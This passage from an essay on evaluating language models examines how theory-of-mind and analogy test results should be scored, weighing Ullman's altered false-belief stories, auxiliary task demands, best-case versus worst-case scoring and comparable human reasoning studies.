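| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% |
| The containers are transparent | first container | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | first container | 97% |
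| Mark phones John to tell him about the move | first container | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | first container | 99% |

In seven of the eight stories, the right answer is the opposite of the original one. In the eighth, Sam cannot read, so she has no reason to believe either answer, and only "chocolate" is clearly wrong. A system that always named the label, or the object's original location, would therefore pass Kosinski's belief questions and fail every alteration, as GPT-3.5 did.

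The model's answer was less firm when Ullman asked indirectly, by having it complete "She loves eating". For the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 assigned the correct answer, "popcorn", a probability of 58%. An earlier version of his paper had reported a failure on this question, and he traced the difference to an accidental double space in the prompt. Because the answer changed with a double space, it is poor evidence that the model has the ability or that it lacks it.

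Ullman concluded that "outlying failure cases should outweigh average success rates". He gave the example of a machine that is supposed to have learned to multiply. It answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but a machine that had memorised the answers to easy questions would get the same results. The times table up to 10 × 10 has only 100 entries, while a table for all pairs of three-digit numbers would need 810,000, so only the hard question tests whether the machine has a general method.

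The kind of error also matters when judging whether an ability is missing. The correct product is 55,593, so an answer of 55,583 would suggest that the machine can multiply but made a slip, while an answer of 40 would not. Ullman's example assumes a complete failure.

In a later version of his study, quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Kosinski pointed out that Ullman had picked two of Kosinski's 40 tasks and written eight true-belief scenarios for them. But Kosinski also made his own test stricter by adding true-belief versions of each story. He counted a task as solved only if the model got every version right, which is worst-case scoring over variants. The newer GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, 2025). GPT-3.5 now matched three-year-olds,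 according to *Making sense of transformer success*.

### The robustness argument, premise by premise

Ullman's reasoning has a general form, which Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, illustrate with a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests. When other instructors set the test, the student does no better than chance. The tutor now suspects that the student cheated, or memorised questions that the tutor had reused. Applied to a language model, the *robustness argument* runs as follows:

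1. If a model has an ability, it should perform robustly on any type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails some task of that type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

The first premise depends heavily on the word "enough". Hardly any task requires one ability alone. To answer the question about Sam, a model must also process the story correctly, know what transparent plastic is like and give its answer in the expected form. Grzankowski and colleagues mention the well-known failure to count the letter r in "strawberry", which usually arises because a language model receives words as chunks of text and has no direct access to single letters. Such a cause of failure is an *auxiliary factor*, meaning that it is not part of the ability under test. If "enough" excludes every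 task with auxiliary demands, the premise is true but applies to almost nothing. If it allows ordinary tasks, the premise is too strong even for people, many of whom will tell you how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. (It was Noah.)

The premise also depends on how broadly one defines the ability. Narrowly defined, theory of mind is the ability to keep someone else's beliefs separate from one's own knowledge. Broadly defined, it also includes knowing what people notice when they look at things. A failure with the transparent bag counts against the broad ability but not necessarily against the narrow one. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem, and they doubt anyone can settle it without taking a position on what beliefs and other mental states are.

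The second premise holds only if the failure is stable and the altered item has a right answer that follows from the story. Most of Ullman's alterations meet both conditions. The story in which Sam cannot read is less clear, because the model has to complete "She believes that the bag is full of" and no word fits well.

The conclusion is only that we should be less confident. But it rests on the claim that the ability is no longer the best explanation, and supporting that claim requires a comparison with other explanations of the failure. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues made such a comparison in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, but badly on recognising a faux pas, where a speaker unknowingly says something hurtful. Follow-up tests traced the poor score to extreme caution about committing to a conclusion,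 not an inability to draw one. Llama-2 had beaten people on the faux pas test, but the follow-up suggested that it did so only because it was biased towards treating speakers as ignorant.

### How much does one failure weigh?

How strongly a failure suggests that an ability is missing depends on how likely the failure would be with and without that ability. Suppose a system either follows a general procedure or matches surface features of items it has seen before. Either kind of system would fail 5% of familiar items. On altered items, a system that follows the general procedure would still fail 5%, but one that matches surface features would fail 80%, so only failures on altered items help distinguish the two.

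| Result | Probability under general procedure | Probability under surface matching | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on a familiar item | 95% | 95% | 1 to 1 |
| Failure on an altered item | 5% | 80% | 16 to 1 for surface matching |
| Pass on an altered item | 95% | 20% | 4.75 to 1 for general procedure |

Under either explanation, the system has a 36% chance of passing twenty familiar items in a row, so doing so isn't evidence for one over the other. Failing a single altered item is 16 times as probable under surface matching as under the other explanation. After one such failure, someone who started with even odds should be 94% confident that the system matches surfaces, however many familiar items it has passed.

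This supports Ullman's rule, but only for failures on items where the two explanations predict different results. Successes on such items also count as evidence, and two successes on altered items favour the general procedure by 22.6 to 1, enough to outweigh one failure. If a system passes seven independent altered items and fails one, the odds in favour of the general procedure are about 3,400 to 1, but the system's worst-case score over the eight variants is still zero. A worst-case score is therefore a poor guide to whether an ability exists, even if failures can outweigh successes.

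The result also depends on how hard the alteration is. If a system using the general procedure would fail half the time and one relying on surface matching would fail 80% of the time, the ratio falls from 16 to 1.6. The person who started with even odds should then be only 62% confident of surface matching.

Ullman advises evaluators to start from a strong presumption that a model has no theory of mind, because people readily see minds where there are none. Even if the odds start at nine to one against the general procedure, two successes on altered tasks would bring them to 2.5 to 1 in favour. A sceptic needs more evidence than a neutral observer, but cannot consistently count failures on altered tasks and ignore successes.

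These ratios can be multiplied only if the results are independent. GPT-3.5's eight failures all came from variations on two stories and may have had a common cause, so they are much weaker evidence than eight independent failures. Running one altered story twenty times shows whether the model fails on it consistently, but shows little about how the model would do on other stories.

### Taking one alteration apart

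An evaluator has to find out why an altered item is hard before deciding whether a failure on it deserves a ratio of 16 or 1.6. GPT-4 still failed some altered items, and the reason remained unclear. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 scored zero on two of five variants of the false-belief task and almost 100% on slightly different ones.

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025) tested models on stories about transparent containers. They took stories that a model fails and added one small piece of information at a time, each corresponding to an inference the model may not be making. In a typical story, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam", and the model has to choose what she loves eating. They ran each version of the 14 scenarios 20 times.

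| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent container | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She also recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She also visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

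The models scored about 20%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so they were consistently choosing the label. Stating explicitly that people can see through the container made no difference, but telling GPT-4 that Anna recognised the contents raised its accuracy to 90%.

The last two rows test simpler explanations. One tests whether a longer story weakens the label's influence by putting more text between the label and the question. A sentence of the same length about recognising the label raised accuracy by only seven points. The other tests whether mentioning any mental act helps. A sentence saying "visualises" raised accuracy to 56%, still 34 points lower than a sentence about recognising the contents.

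Pi and colleagues conclude that resemblance to training examples is an unlikely explanation of GPT-4's success, because their improved stories are no closer to Kosinski's originals than the failed ones were. But they also conclude that a person with a robust theory of mind would not need to be told that someone who looks into a clear container recognises what is there. That inference is arguably part of theory of mind, and with the added sentence, GPT-4 no longer had to make it. It still had to infer what Anna likes to eat from her knowledge and her delight.

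*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) instead favours the view that such errors come from a poor grasp of the physical world, since a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. The SCALPEL results don't fit this view well, because if the models had not known what transparency means, the explanation that anyone can see inside should have helped. The models failed to infer that someone who looks at the contents will recognise them. Whether that inference belongs to theory of mind or to general knowledge is another case of the specificity problem.

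Strachan and colleagues found that people, too, did relatively poorly on the transparent version, as Pi and colleagues note. Failing it is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability than Ullman's description of the alterations as trivial would suggest.

### Newer models and the problem of published variants

Ullman expected later models to pass his alterations, but he doubted that this would prove much. He described rules for making more variants but declined to provide a program or a full benchmark, because a model could then train on the output. It would get better at the known exceptions without researchers learning what it had picked up. In a footnote, he apologised to future researchers for publishing his eight variants.

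Once an altered item is in the training data, a surface matcher passes it as often as any other familiar item, so neither a pass nor a failure on it distinguishes between the two explanations. Fodor argues that this soon happens to most public benchmarks, and that a model can also pick up the statistical patterns of a test without memorising its answers.

For this reason, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles. They tested GPT-5 and other models from the same period, which are about a year older than today's leading systems, and reported results for seven of the eight alterations, with two questions each. A correct, well-reasoned answer earned one point. A near miss, or a mistake that the model corrected when asked to explain its answer, earned half a point.

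| Model | Five alterations (out of 10) | Transparent containers (out of 2) | "On" instead of "in" (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 7 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 failed all of these alterations in 2023. Newer models pass most of them, and their failures on the other two look less like a missing ability when one reads the stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. Adu then comes back into the room, and the story includes a line saying that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. The expected answer is that he will look for the flower on the suitcase, because he can see it there.

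De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they cannot picture the scene. But neither story includes a sentence about Adu looking around, although Ullman's original "on" version did. Someone who has just walked in might well head for the chest. The models also did well on another story, in which Jake is close enough to a see-through shoe box to read its label. They can apparently take transparency into account when the story makes clear that the character is looking. By the earlier reckoning, the ratio for a failure that a competent reader might share is not far from 1 to 1.

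Leaked answers do not explain the successes well either. The new stories closely follow the structure of Ullman's, and Grzankowski and colleagues warn that changing names and objects may not make an item new enough. But Ullman published all eight alterations together, so a model that had learned his answers should have passed the last two as well.

The two rows for Claude show that the same model can fail more often when it answers without reasoning first. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box, writes the label himself and then reads the label, which says "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained Nike shoes. When asked why, it reversed its answer and explained that Jake had packed the toys and written the label. The follow-up question may have hinted that the first answer was wrong, and there was only one obvious alternative, but the explanation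 was correct. De Haan and colleagues conclude that such models already had much of the necessary skill and that reasoning makes them use it more reliably.

A separate false-belief test in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also shows progress between model generations. GPT-5 gave almost 100% probability to the container where the character should look, in every condition and at every reasoning level. In one condition, the older GPT-4o gave it only 43%.

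### Tests of other kinds

*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining different kinds of evidence, as researchers do with animals and young children, because results from one kind of test can always be explained in several ways. Three recent studies do more than alter a few famous stories.

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 192 passages in which someone moves an object. In half of the passages a second character sees the move, and in the other half that character is away. A fixed rule such as "name the first location" therefore scores 50%, unlike on Kosinski's original stories. Fourteen models (34%) gave reliably different answers depending on what the character knew. The best model reached 74.5% accuracy and the average was 56.4%, compared with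 82.7% for people.

These results set a lower limit on what training on text can produce. They don't describe the leading models of 2026, because Trott and colleagues left out closed commercial systems and compared the probabilities of two possible next words without letting the models reason. Accuracy rose by about eight points with each tenfold increase in parameters. With only 12 basic scenarios, the study may also have missed small effects of knowledge in the models that showed no clear effect.

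Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) use a more demanding test in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They take the word "theory" literally, so someone with a theory of mind has a causal model of how beliefs, desires and costs lead to actions. This causal model should be coherent, apply equally to situations that differ only on the surface, and work in both directions, from mental states to actions and back.

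In the first setting, a character stands next to a closed box, with a basket 50 steps away. Each container may hold apples, oranges or both, and the character has beliefs about the contents and likes one or both fruits. GPT-4o predicted which container the character would open for all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. Its predictions agreed best with a rational model that used beliefs, desires and costs together, so GPT-4o passed the test of coherence.

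Muchovej and colleagues then moved the same problem to a film festival, with one film starting in 5 minutes and another in 90. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When it worked backwards from an action, its inferences about beliefs correlated fairly well across settings (0.78), but its inferences about desires hardly did (0.18). It also did not reliably infer mental states that, by its own predictions, would have led to the action.

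This evidence is stronger in one respect than a failure on an altered story, because it rests on conflicts between the model's own answers and does not depend on an answer key. But crossing a room and waiting an extra 85 minutes are different burdens, so a sensible observer might make different predictions in the two settings. In the first setting, the rational choice is the box in 85% of cases, which leaves little variation for measuring a correlation. Muchovej and colleagues ran the test in November 2024 on one model that answered without a separate reasoning phase. They expected other models to perform similarly but did not test any.

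In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) replaced stories with games in which a player earns points by anticipating an opponent. In one, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer is a program that adapts to what the player seems to expect. GPT-5 did about as well as people in this game, and better than them in a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication.

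In the employee game, GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points under the ordinary instructions, far below people. When Sohail and colleagues had it predict the employer's move before each choice, its average rose to 27.8, which was not significantly different from people's. The new prompt gave no extra information about the employer, so the first result did not show that GPT-4.1 was unable to play well. Its predictions were also better than chance. But Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 14.2 to 22.4 points under the same prompt even though its predictions were worse than chance, so its improvement must have come from something other than predicting the employer correctly.

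## When does a success under the best conditions show that an ability is there?

GPT-4.1 played the employee game far better once the researchers had it predict its opponent's move, so its first score had understated what it could do. Such cases suggest a general argument for best-case scores. An obstacle unrelated to the ability, such as a confusing answer format, can lower a model's score but can't give the model an ability it lacks. The score obtained with the fewest obstacles should therefore be the most accurate measure of the ability.

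A simple formula shows what this argument assumes. Suppose a system's ability would produce the right answer to an item with probability a, and nothing blocks the ability with probability q. When the ability doesn't deliver, the system still gets the item right by some other route with probability g. Then

- score = aq + (1 − aq)g

If a is 0.9, q is 0.6 and g is zero, the system scores 54%. Removing every obstacle raises q to 1 and the score to 90%, which equals a. As long as g is zero, no condition can raise the expected score above a, so the highest score is the best estimate of the ability. But g is rarely zero, because guessing, leaked answers and hints in the prompt all raise it, and a system with no ability scores g. An evaluator who searches for the conditions with the highest score will favour conditions that raise g as readily as those that raise q.

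In an early version of their paper, Millière and Rathkopf defined competence as the capacity to succeed "under ideal conditions". They changed this to "fair testing conditions" in the 2026 version because ideal conditions could include lucky ones, such as a test whose correct answers happen to be words that the model often produces anyway. Conditions are fair if auxiliary factors do not impede the mechanisms behind the ability.

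### Three kinds of obstacle

Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary factor. One is the *task demand*, an extra job that a test imposes, as when a grammar test requires the model to answer questions about grammar. The extra job counts as a demand if it lowers performance, and as auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability being tested.

A *computational bottleneck* limits how much work the system can do on the task itself. A student may fail to solve a problem in their head and then solve it with pen and paper. Similarly, a language model that has to answer immediately can do only a fixed amount of computation, while one that writes out its reasoning first can do more.

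Millière and Rathkopf demonstrate this with an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation before it produces a word. In one test item, someone making lamps out of glow sticks and jars has to get larger jars because something was too big, and the model must identify what was too big. With few repetitions it ranks "jars" higher, and with more it ranks the correct answer, "glow sticks", higher. A single item with two possible answers is weak evidence, but the model's developers also found that its scores on reasoning benchmarks rose with the number of repetitions. The prompt stayed the same, so the improvement cannot have come from a hint.

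*Mechanistic interference* occurs when a network has learned a way to solve a problem but another process inside it disrupts the result. For example, Nanda and colleagues found that a small network trained on modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face (9 + 5 = 2), can develop a general method while memorised answers still disrupt its performance on new sums. Its test score improves only when further training removes the memorised answers.

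Millière and Rathkopf argue that an ability which something else keeps overriding is not merely fragile, because researchers can isolate the general method inside the network and show that it works. If they are right, even a best-case score can be too low, because no prompt may stop the interference. But a method that is always overridden is of no use to someone who only wants correct answers.

### How the method of asking changes the score

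Infants of six to nine months look at an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for a similar effect in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters by testing each of four abilities with a more demanding and a less demanding method.

| Ability | More demanding method | Less demanding method |
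|---|---|---|
| Analogies between rows of digits | Model writes the missing digits | Researchers compare the probabilities of fixed options |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Model writes the answer | Researchers compare the right answer with the tempting one |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Model answers a question about what comes next | Researchers read off the probability of the right word |
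| Grammar | Model says which of two sentences is better | Researchers compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

Making a test less demanding is different from making it easier. Larger numbers make an arithmetic problem harder, whereas putting the same problem in a story adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic.

The less demanding methods generally gave higher scores, and the gap tended to be widest for the smallest models. The gap barely changed with model size in the Pythia family, which had far less training data than the others. Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model on analogies and word prediction at ten points in its training, and both abilities appeared earlier under the less demanding method. They attribute these results to the capacity needed to interpret a question and hold on to an intermediate result, which a small or barely trained model lacks.

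For the first two abilities, guessing is another possible explanation. Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. Suppose a weak model can't solve the problems and guesses. It picks the right one of two options half the time (log odds of 0) but writes the right answer only 1% of the time (−4.6). A strong model might score 80% when choosing (1.4) and 60% when writing (0.4). The gap is 4.6 for the weak model and only 1.0 for the strong one, even though the weak model had no hidden ability.

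The results on tempting answers fit this worry. A typical problem says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but people tend to think of $3 first. The small models gave slightly more probability to the right answer than to the tempting one, but they gave far more to odd answers than to either. Their slight preference for the right answer therefore doesn't show that they can overcome a pull toward the tempting one.

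The grammar test is better evidence, because guessing gives 50% under both methods. The Pythia and OLMo models did barely better than chance when asked which sentence was better, but they assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability more often than they chose it when asked. The most likely reason is sensitivity to grammar, since the two sentences in each pair were closely matched in words and length. An evaluator who had only asked the models to choose would have concluded that they could not tell the sentences apart.

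### The dispute over letter-string analogies

An instructive disagreement about auxiliary factors concerns a simple kind of puzzle. If a b c d changes to a b c e, how should i j k l change? Most people answer i j k m. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 outscored the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these puzzles, and concluded that it could reason by analogy.

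In *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected that GPT-3 might be reproducing its training data. They posed the problems in a scrambled alphabet, which the solver could see.

In an alphabet reordered so that n comes after t and s comes after c, b f z t might change to b f z n. The same change turns p d i c into p d i s. GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly all types of problem.

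Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the test more systematic by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replacing the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse as the alphabet became less familiar. On the hardest problems, people and models all did badly, with 26% for people and 20% for GPT-4.

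#### The reply that counting was the obstacle

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025) that a scrambled alphabet requires counting positions in a list, which language models do badly. In their test, GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the problems, while a version that could write and run code did about as well as people. It used the code to look up each letter's position without being told to. When the researchers told it not to run code, its score fell to 22.5%.

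Reasoning in words before answering also helped GPT-4, but it still performed well below both people and the version with code. The improvement therefore came mostly from the code, not just from more time to think.

In an earlier version of the paper (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024), GPT-4 with code solved 70 of 120 problems, or 58%, but its success depended heavily on the type of change.

| Change to the string | Solved with code (out of 20) |
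|---|---|
| Replace the last letter with a later one | 19 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 18 |
| Replace the first letter with an earlier one | 16 |
| Extend the sequence | 11 |
| Sort the letters | 6 |
| Replace a letter that is out of place | 0 |

Trouble with counting explains the failures on extending a sequence. All nine occurred on problems where the added letter was two steps further on and GPT-4 had not used code to measure the step. Counting does not explain the failures in the last two rows, because a program that has the letters' positions can easily sort them. In 22 of those 34 failures, GPT-4 followed a simpler rule that also fitted the example. For instance, if x k l y w changes to x y l k w, the letters are now in alphabetical order, but the second and fourth letters have also been swapped. People often make the same kind of error.

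Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation. They argue that a solver needs to know only what comes next in the list, not that b is the sixth letter. In their separate check, GPT-4 named the next letter every time and the previous one at least 97% of the time. Yet Webb and colleagues found that when two letters were at most two steps apart in either direction, GPT-4 could state the distance between them only 10.8% of the time.

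These results are compatible because the two checks test different parts of the problem. The solver has to notice that n comes right after t, and then find the letter after c. GPT-4 could go from a letter to its neighbour but mostly could not say how two given letters were related. This failure could count as a lack of analogical reasoning or as a separate obstacle to it, depending on how broadly one defines the ability, as with theory of mind. Noticing a relation is central to analogy, but a person who counts badly may still be good at analogies.

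*Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review, takes the drop in scores on unfamiliar alphabets as a sign of trouble with several parts of analogical reasoning, including re-representation, which means recasting a problem in a more useful form. GPT-4 with code recast the problems on its own by turning letters into numbers, and it used the code only to look the numbers up. This counts in favour of Webb and colleagues, since the model itself supplied the step that the review treats as part of the ability.

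#### Where the dispute stands

GPT-4 also failed on problems that required no counting, so counting cannot be the whole explanation. Lewis and Mitchell gave it grids of digits with one cell missing. It solved 81% when the gap was in its usual place, the bottom right corner, and 48% when the gap could be anywhere, although it could identify where the gap was. People scored 72% and 77% respectively. The gap's position may be another auxiliary factor, because when the gap is at the end, a model only has to continue the text, as it was trained to do.

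*Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) compared how four models from 2024, adults, and children aged seven to nine solved the same kinds of letter-string problems in three alphabets.

| | Latin letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
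| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The counting explanation fits Claude 3.5 least well. The model could name the letters or symbols one and two places away about equally well in all three alphabets, but its accuracy on the analogies still fell by 22 points. However, Stevenson and colleagues limited every answer to ten tokens (word fragments), so the models could not reason in writing or run code. The results show what these models could do when they had to answer immediately.

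Accuracy clearly falls when the alphabet is altered. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of Llama-3.1 70B, also found that the model did worse the more the alphabet departed from the usual order. The code experiment showed that GPT-4 could find and apply rules in an alphabet it had not memorised, once code located the letters. With code, GPT-4 thus had a good part of the disputed ability, which it could not use reliably when answering directly.

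None of these letter-string experiments tested models trained to reason at length before answering. Early models of that kind were not robust on a related test. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* that DeepSeek R1's score on matrix puzzles fell from 80.6% to 23.2% when the puzzles had longer rules, a wider range of values and uncertain input. But these changes also made the puzzles harder, so the drop is weak evidence about whether R1 had the ability in the simpler case.

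### When the success comes from somewhere else

A success under the best conditions doesn't show an ability if those conditions give away the answer. Melanie Mitchell retells a well-known example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In 1904 a German commission concluded that a horse called Clever Hans could do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had learned to stop tapping when the questioner's expression changed, so he succeeded when the questioner unwittingly gave him the answer.

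A prompt can do the same for a language model by including a worked example that closely resembles the test item, or by breaking the problem into steps so small that the evaluator has done the reasoning. Such a prompt raises g in the formula.

Whether a tool supplies an ability or removes an obstacle to showing it depends on the ability being tested. A calculator does the multiplication for a model in a multiplication test, but only removes the obstacle of arithmetic in a test of planning a household budget. An evaluator who credits an ability to the model together with its tools should say so, because the model may not have the ability without them.

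Memorised items are a particular danger for best-case scores. If the original wording of a leaked question is among the conditions tried, the item can count as solved under the best-case rule even if the system fails every new version.

A system can reach a correct answer using the wrong rule. Mitchell's group asked models and people to solve visual puzzles and state the rule they had used. When the models' answers were correct, the stated rule was the intended one about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The rest of the models' rules were wrong or fitted the examples without capturing the intended idea. A model may not have used the rule it stated, so this is only indirect evidence of how it got the answer.

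#### Choosing the best prompt

Trying many prompts inflates the best score even if none of them helps. Suppose a system guesses on 20 two-choice items, and an evaluator tests it with 20 wordings of the prompt, with independent guesses each time. Each wording has a 2% chance of scoring at least 75% (15 correct answers). The best of the 20 wordings has a 34% chance of scoring that high, and its score averages 71%. With 200 items, the best wording would average about 57%.

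The remedy is to choose the wording using one set of items and test it on another. On new items, the guesser's winning wording averages 50%. The test set must still be large enough, since a score near 50% has a standard error of 11 points with 20 items and 5 points with 100.

Lewis and Mitchell reported results from the best of three prompt formats, and Stevenson and colleagues reported results from the best of five. Choosing the best format could have raised the scores through luck, but only by a point or two, because each model gave hundreds or thousands of answers. Since this luck would have raised the models' scores, it cannot explain their failures.

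Choosing the best wording separately for each item is much riskier. On a two-choice test, one prompt might tell the model to answer A and another might tell it to answer B. A model that follows these instructions gets each item right under one of the prompts, so its item-by-item best-case score is 100%. Testing on new items would expose the problem, because an evaluator who had to pick a prompt without seeing the answer key would be right only half the time. Repeating the runs on the same items would not, because each prompt would produce the same answers again.

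### What does it mean to say that a system "can" do something?

Even when hints and luck are ruled out, evaluators may disagree about how often a system must succeed to count as able to do a task. By the weakest standard, one success is enough. A single success is weaker evidence of the ability if it could easily have happened without it. The table assumes that a system makes ten attempts, and that one with the ability would almost certainly succeed at least once.

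| What the system must produce | Lucky success on one attempt | At least one lucky success in ten | Ratio in favour of the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two options | 50% | 99.9% | 1.0 to 1 |
| One of four options | 25% | 94% | 1.1 to 1 |
| One letter of the alphabet | 3.8% | 32% | 3.1 to 1 |
| A five-digit number | 0.001% | 0.01% | 9,000 to 1 |

One success in ten attempts at a multiple-choice question is almost no evidence of ability, because guessing could easily produce it. One correct five-digit product is strong evidence against guessing, but weaker evidence against memorisation, which can produce long answers as easily as short ones. The letter-string problems fall in between. A system that copies the first three letters of a four-letter answer only has to guess the last, so the answer is easier to guess than its length suggests.

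The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin proposed a stricter reading in 2024, a conditional analysis of model abilities. Roughly, a model has an ability if it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried". This definition doesn't count lucky successes, or failures in which the model was doing something else. For example, a base model may respond to a question with more questions because it is continuing what looks like a list.

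It is hard to tell when a model is trying. If evaluators count only successful attempts as real ones, a single accidental success is enough to show an ability. They need a sign of trying that does not depend on success, such as an answer of the right kind or written reasoning about the problem. They also have to decide how often a model must succeed to count as doing the task "reliably".

On the most demanding reading, a system can do something only if it succeeds across a stated range of conditions. A model might solve a type of problem 95% of the time with one clear prompt and 20% of the time with four ordinary ones. On Harding and Sharadin's reading, it has the ability if the clear prompt gets it to try, but on the demanding reading it doesn't if the stated range includes all five prompts. The demanding reading also means that a failure in unfamiliar alphabets limits what an evaluator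 can claim about GPT-4, whatever caused the failure.

No score can show which reading of "ability" is right. Nathanael Jo and Ashia Wilson argued in 2025 that anyone who treats a benchmark score as evidence of a capability has already assumed a theory of what capabilities are and how they show up in tests. A best-case score is direct evidence of an ability under the weakest reading. Under the other readings, an evaluator has to set the favourable conditions first and then measure how often the system succeeds under them.

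### How to tell a removed obstacle from added help

When a change in the set-up turns failure into success, an evaluator can test whether the change removed an obstacle or supplied part of the answer. One way is to offer similar help without the part that is supposed to matter. Webb and colleagues did this by using the version of GPT-4 that could run code but telling it not to. In the stories about transparent containers, a sentence about recognising the label served the same purpose.

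Another test is to give the same help to a system that almost certainly lacks the ability. If that system improves just as much, the help explains the improvement. For example, a small model that has never learned to multiply will still get the right product from a calculator.

Pfungst's method also applies to prompts. Prompt writers should work without seeing the answers, and they should use the same prompt for every item, so that it cannot carry information about any one of them.

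Testing a model on new items shows whether its success depends on memory. The letter-string problems in the scrambled alphabet were public before GPT-4's training data ended, so Webb and colleagues made up another alphabet. GPT-4 with code execution did about equally well on both. This makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation, although it does not show how well the model would do on other kinds of analogies.

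An evaluator can also work out which items the supposed obstacle should affect. Stevenson and colleagues tested each rule separately and found that the models could repeat a letter or symbol in any alphabet but had trouble stepping backwards or two places forwards in the list of symbols. Repetition requires no knowledge of the order, so this pattern suggests that the models had trouble handling the order rather than a general inability to apply rules to unfamiliar symbols.

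Sometimes researchers can look inside the model. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Yang, Campbell, Webb and colleagues (2025), does this for abstract reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf recommend such work when behaviour fits several explanations, but they warn that a mechanism found in a network can contribute little to what the network does. To check, researchers would have to switch the mechanism off and see whether the successes disappear.

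For letter strings, an experiment could distinguish between the explanations better than running code does. The evaluator prints each letter's position beside it, so that b f z t appears as b6 f7 z8 t9, and asks for an immediate answer. The model no longer has to count, but it still has to find the relation and apply it. If accuracy rises to the level that GPT-4 reached with code, counting was the main obstacle. If it stays near 22%, the code must have helped in some other way.

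## Are people and machines judged by the same rule?

People also solve a problem in one form and fail it in another. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s, and their conclusions depend on the choice between best-case and worst-case scoring as much as conclusions about AI do. Most adults lack elementary logic and have little grasp of probability if they are scored by their worst results, but most can handle both if they are scored by their best.

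### Logic and probability in different wordings

The best-known example in logic is the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Stich's *Is Man a Rational Animal?* describes a typical version. People see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The answer is E and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule. Many people choose the 5, which cannot break it, and most leave out the 4.

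In another version, the cards stand for four customers in a bar: one drinking beer, one drinking Coke, one aged 25 and one aged 16. The rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 20, and the correct answer is to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Stich reports that about 75% of college students solve this version, compared with 25% for the version with letters and numbers.

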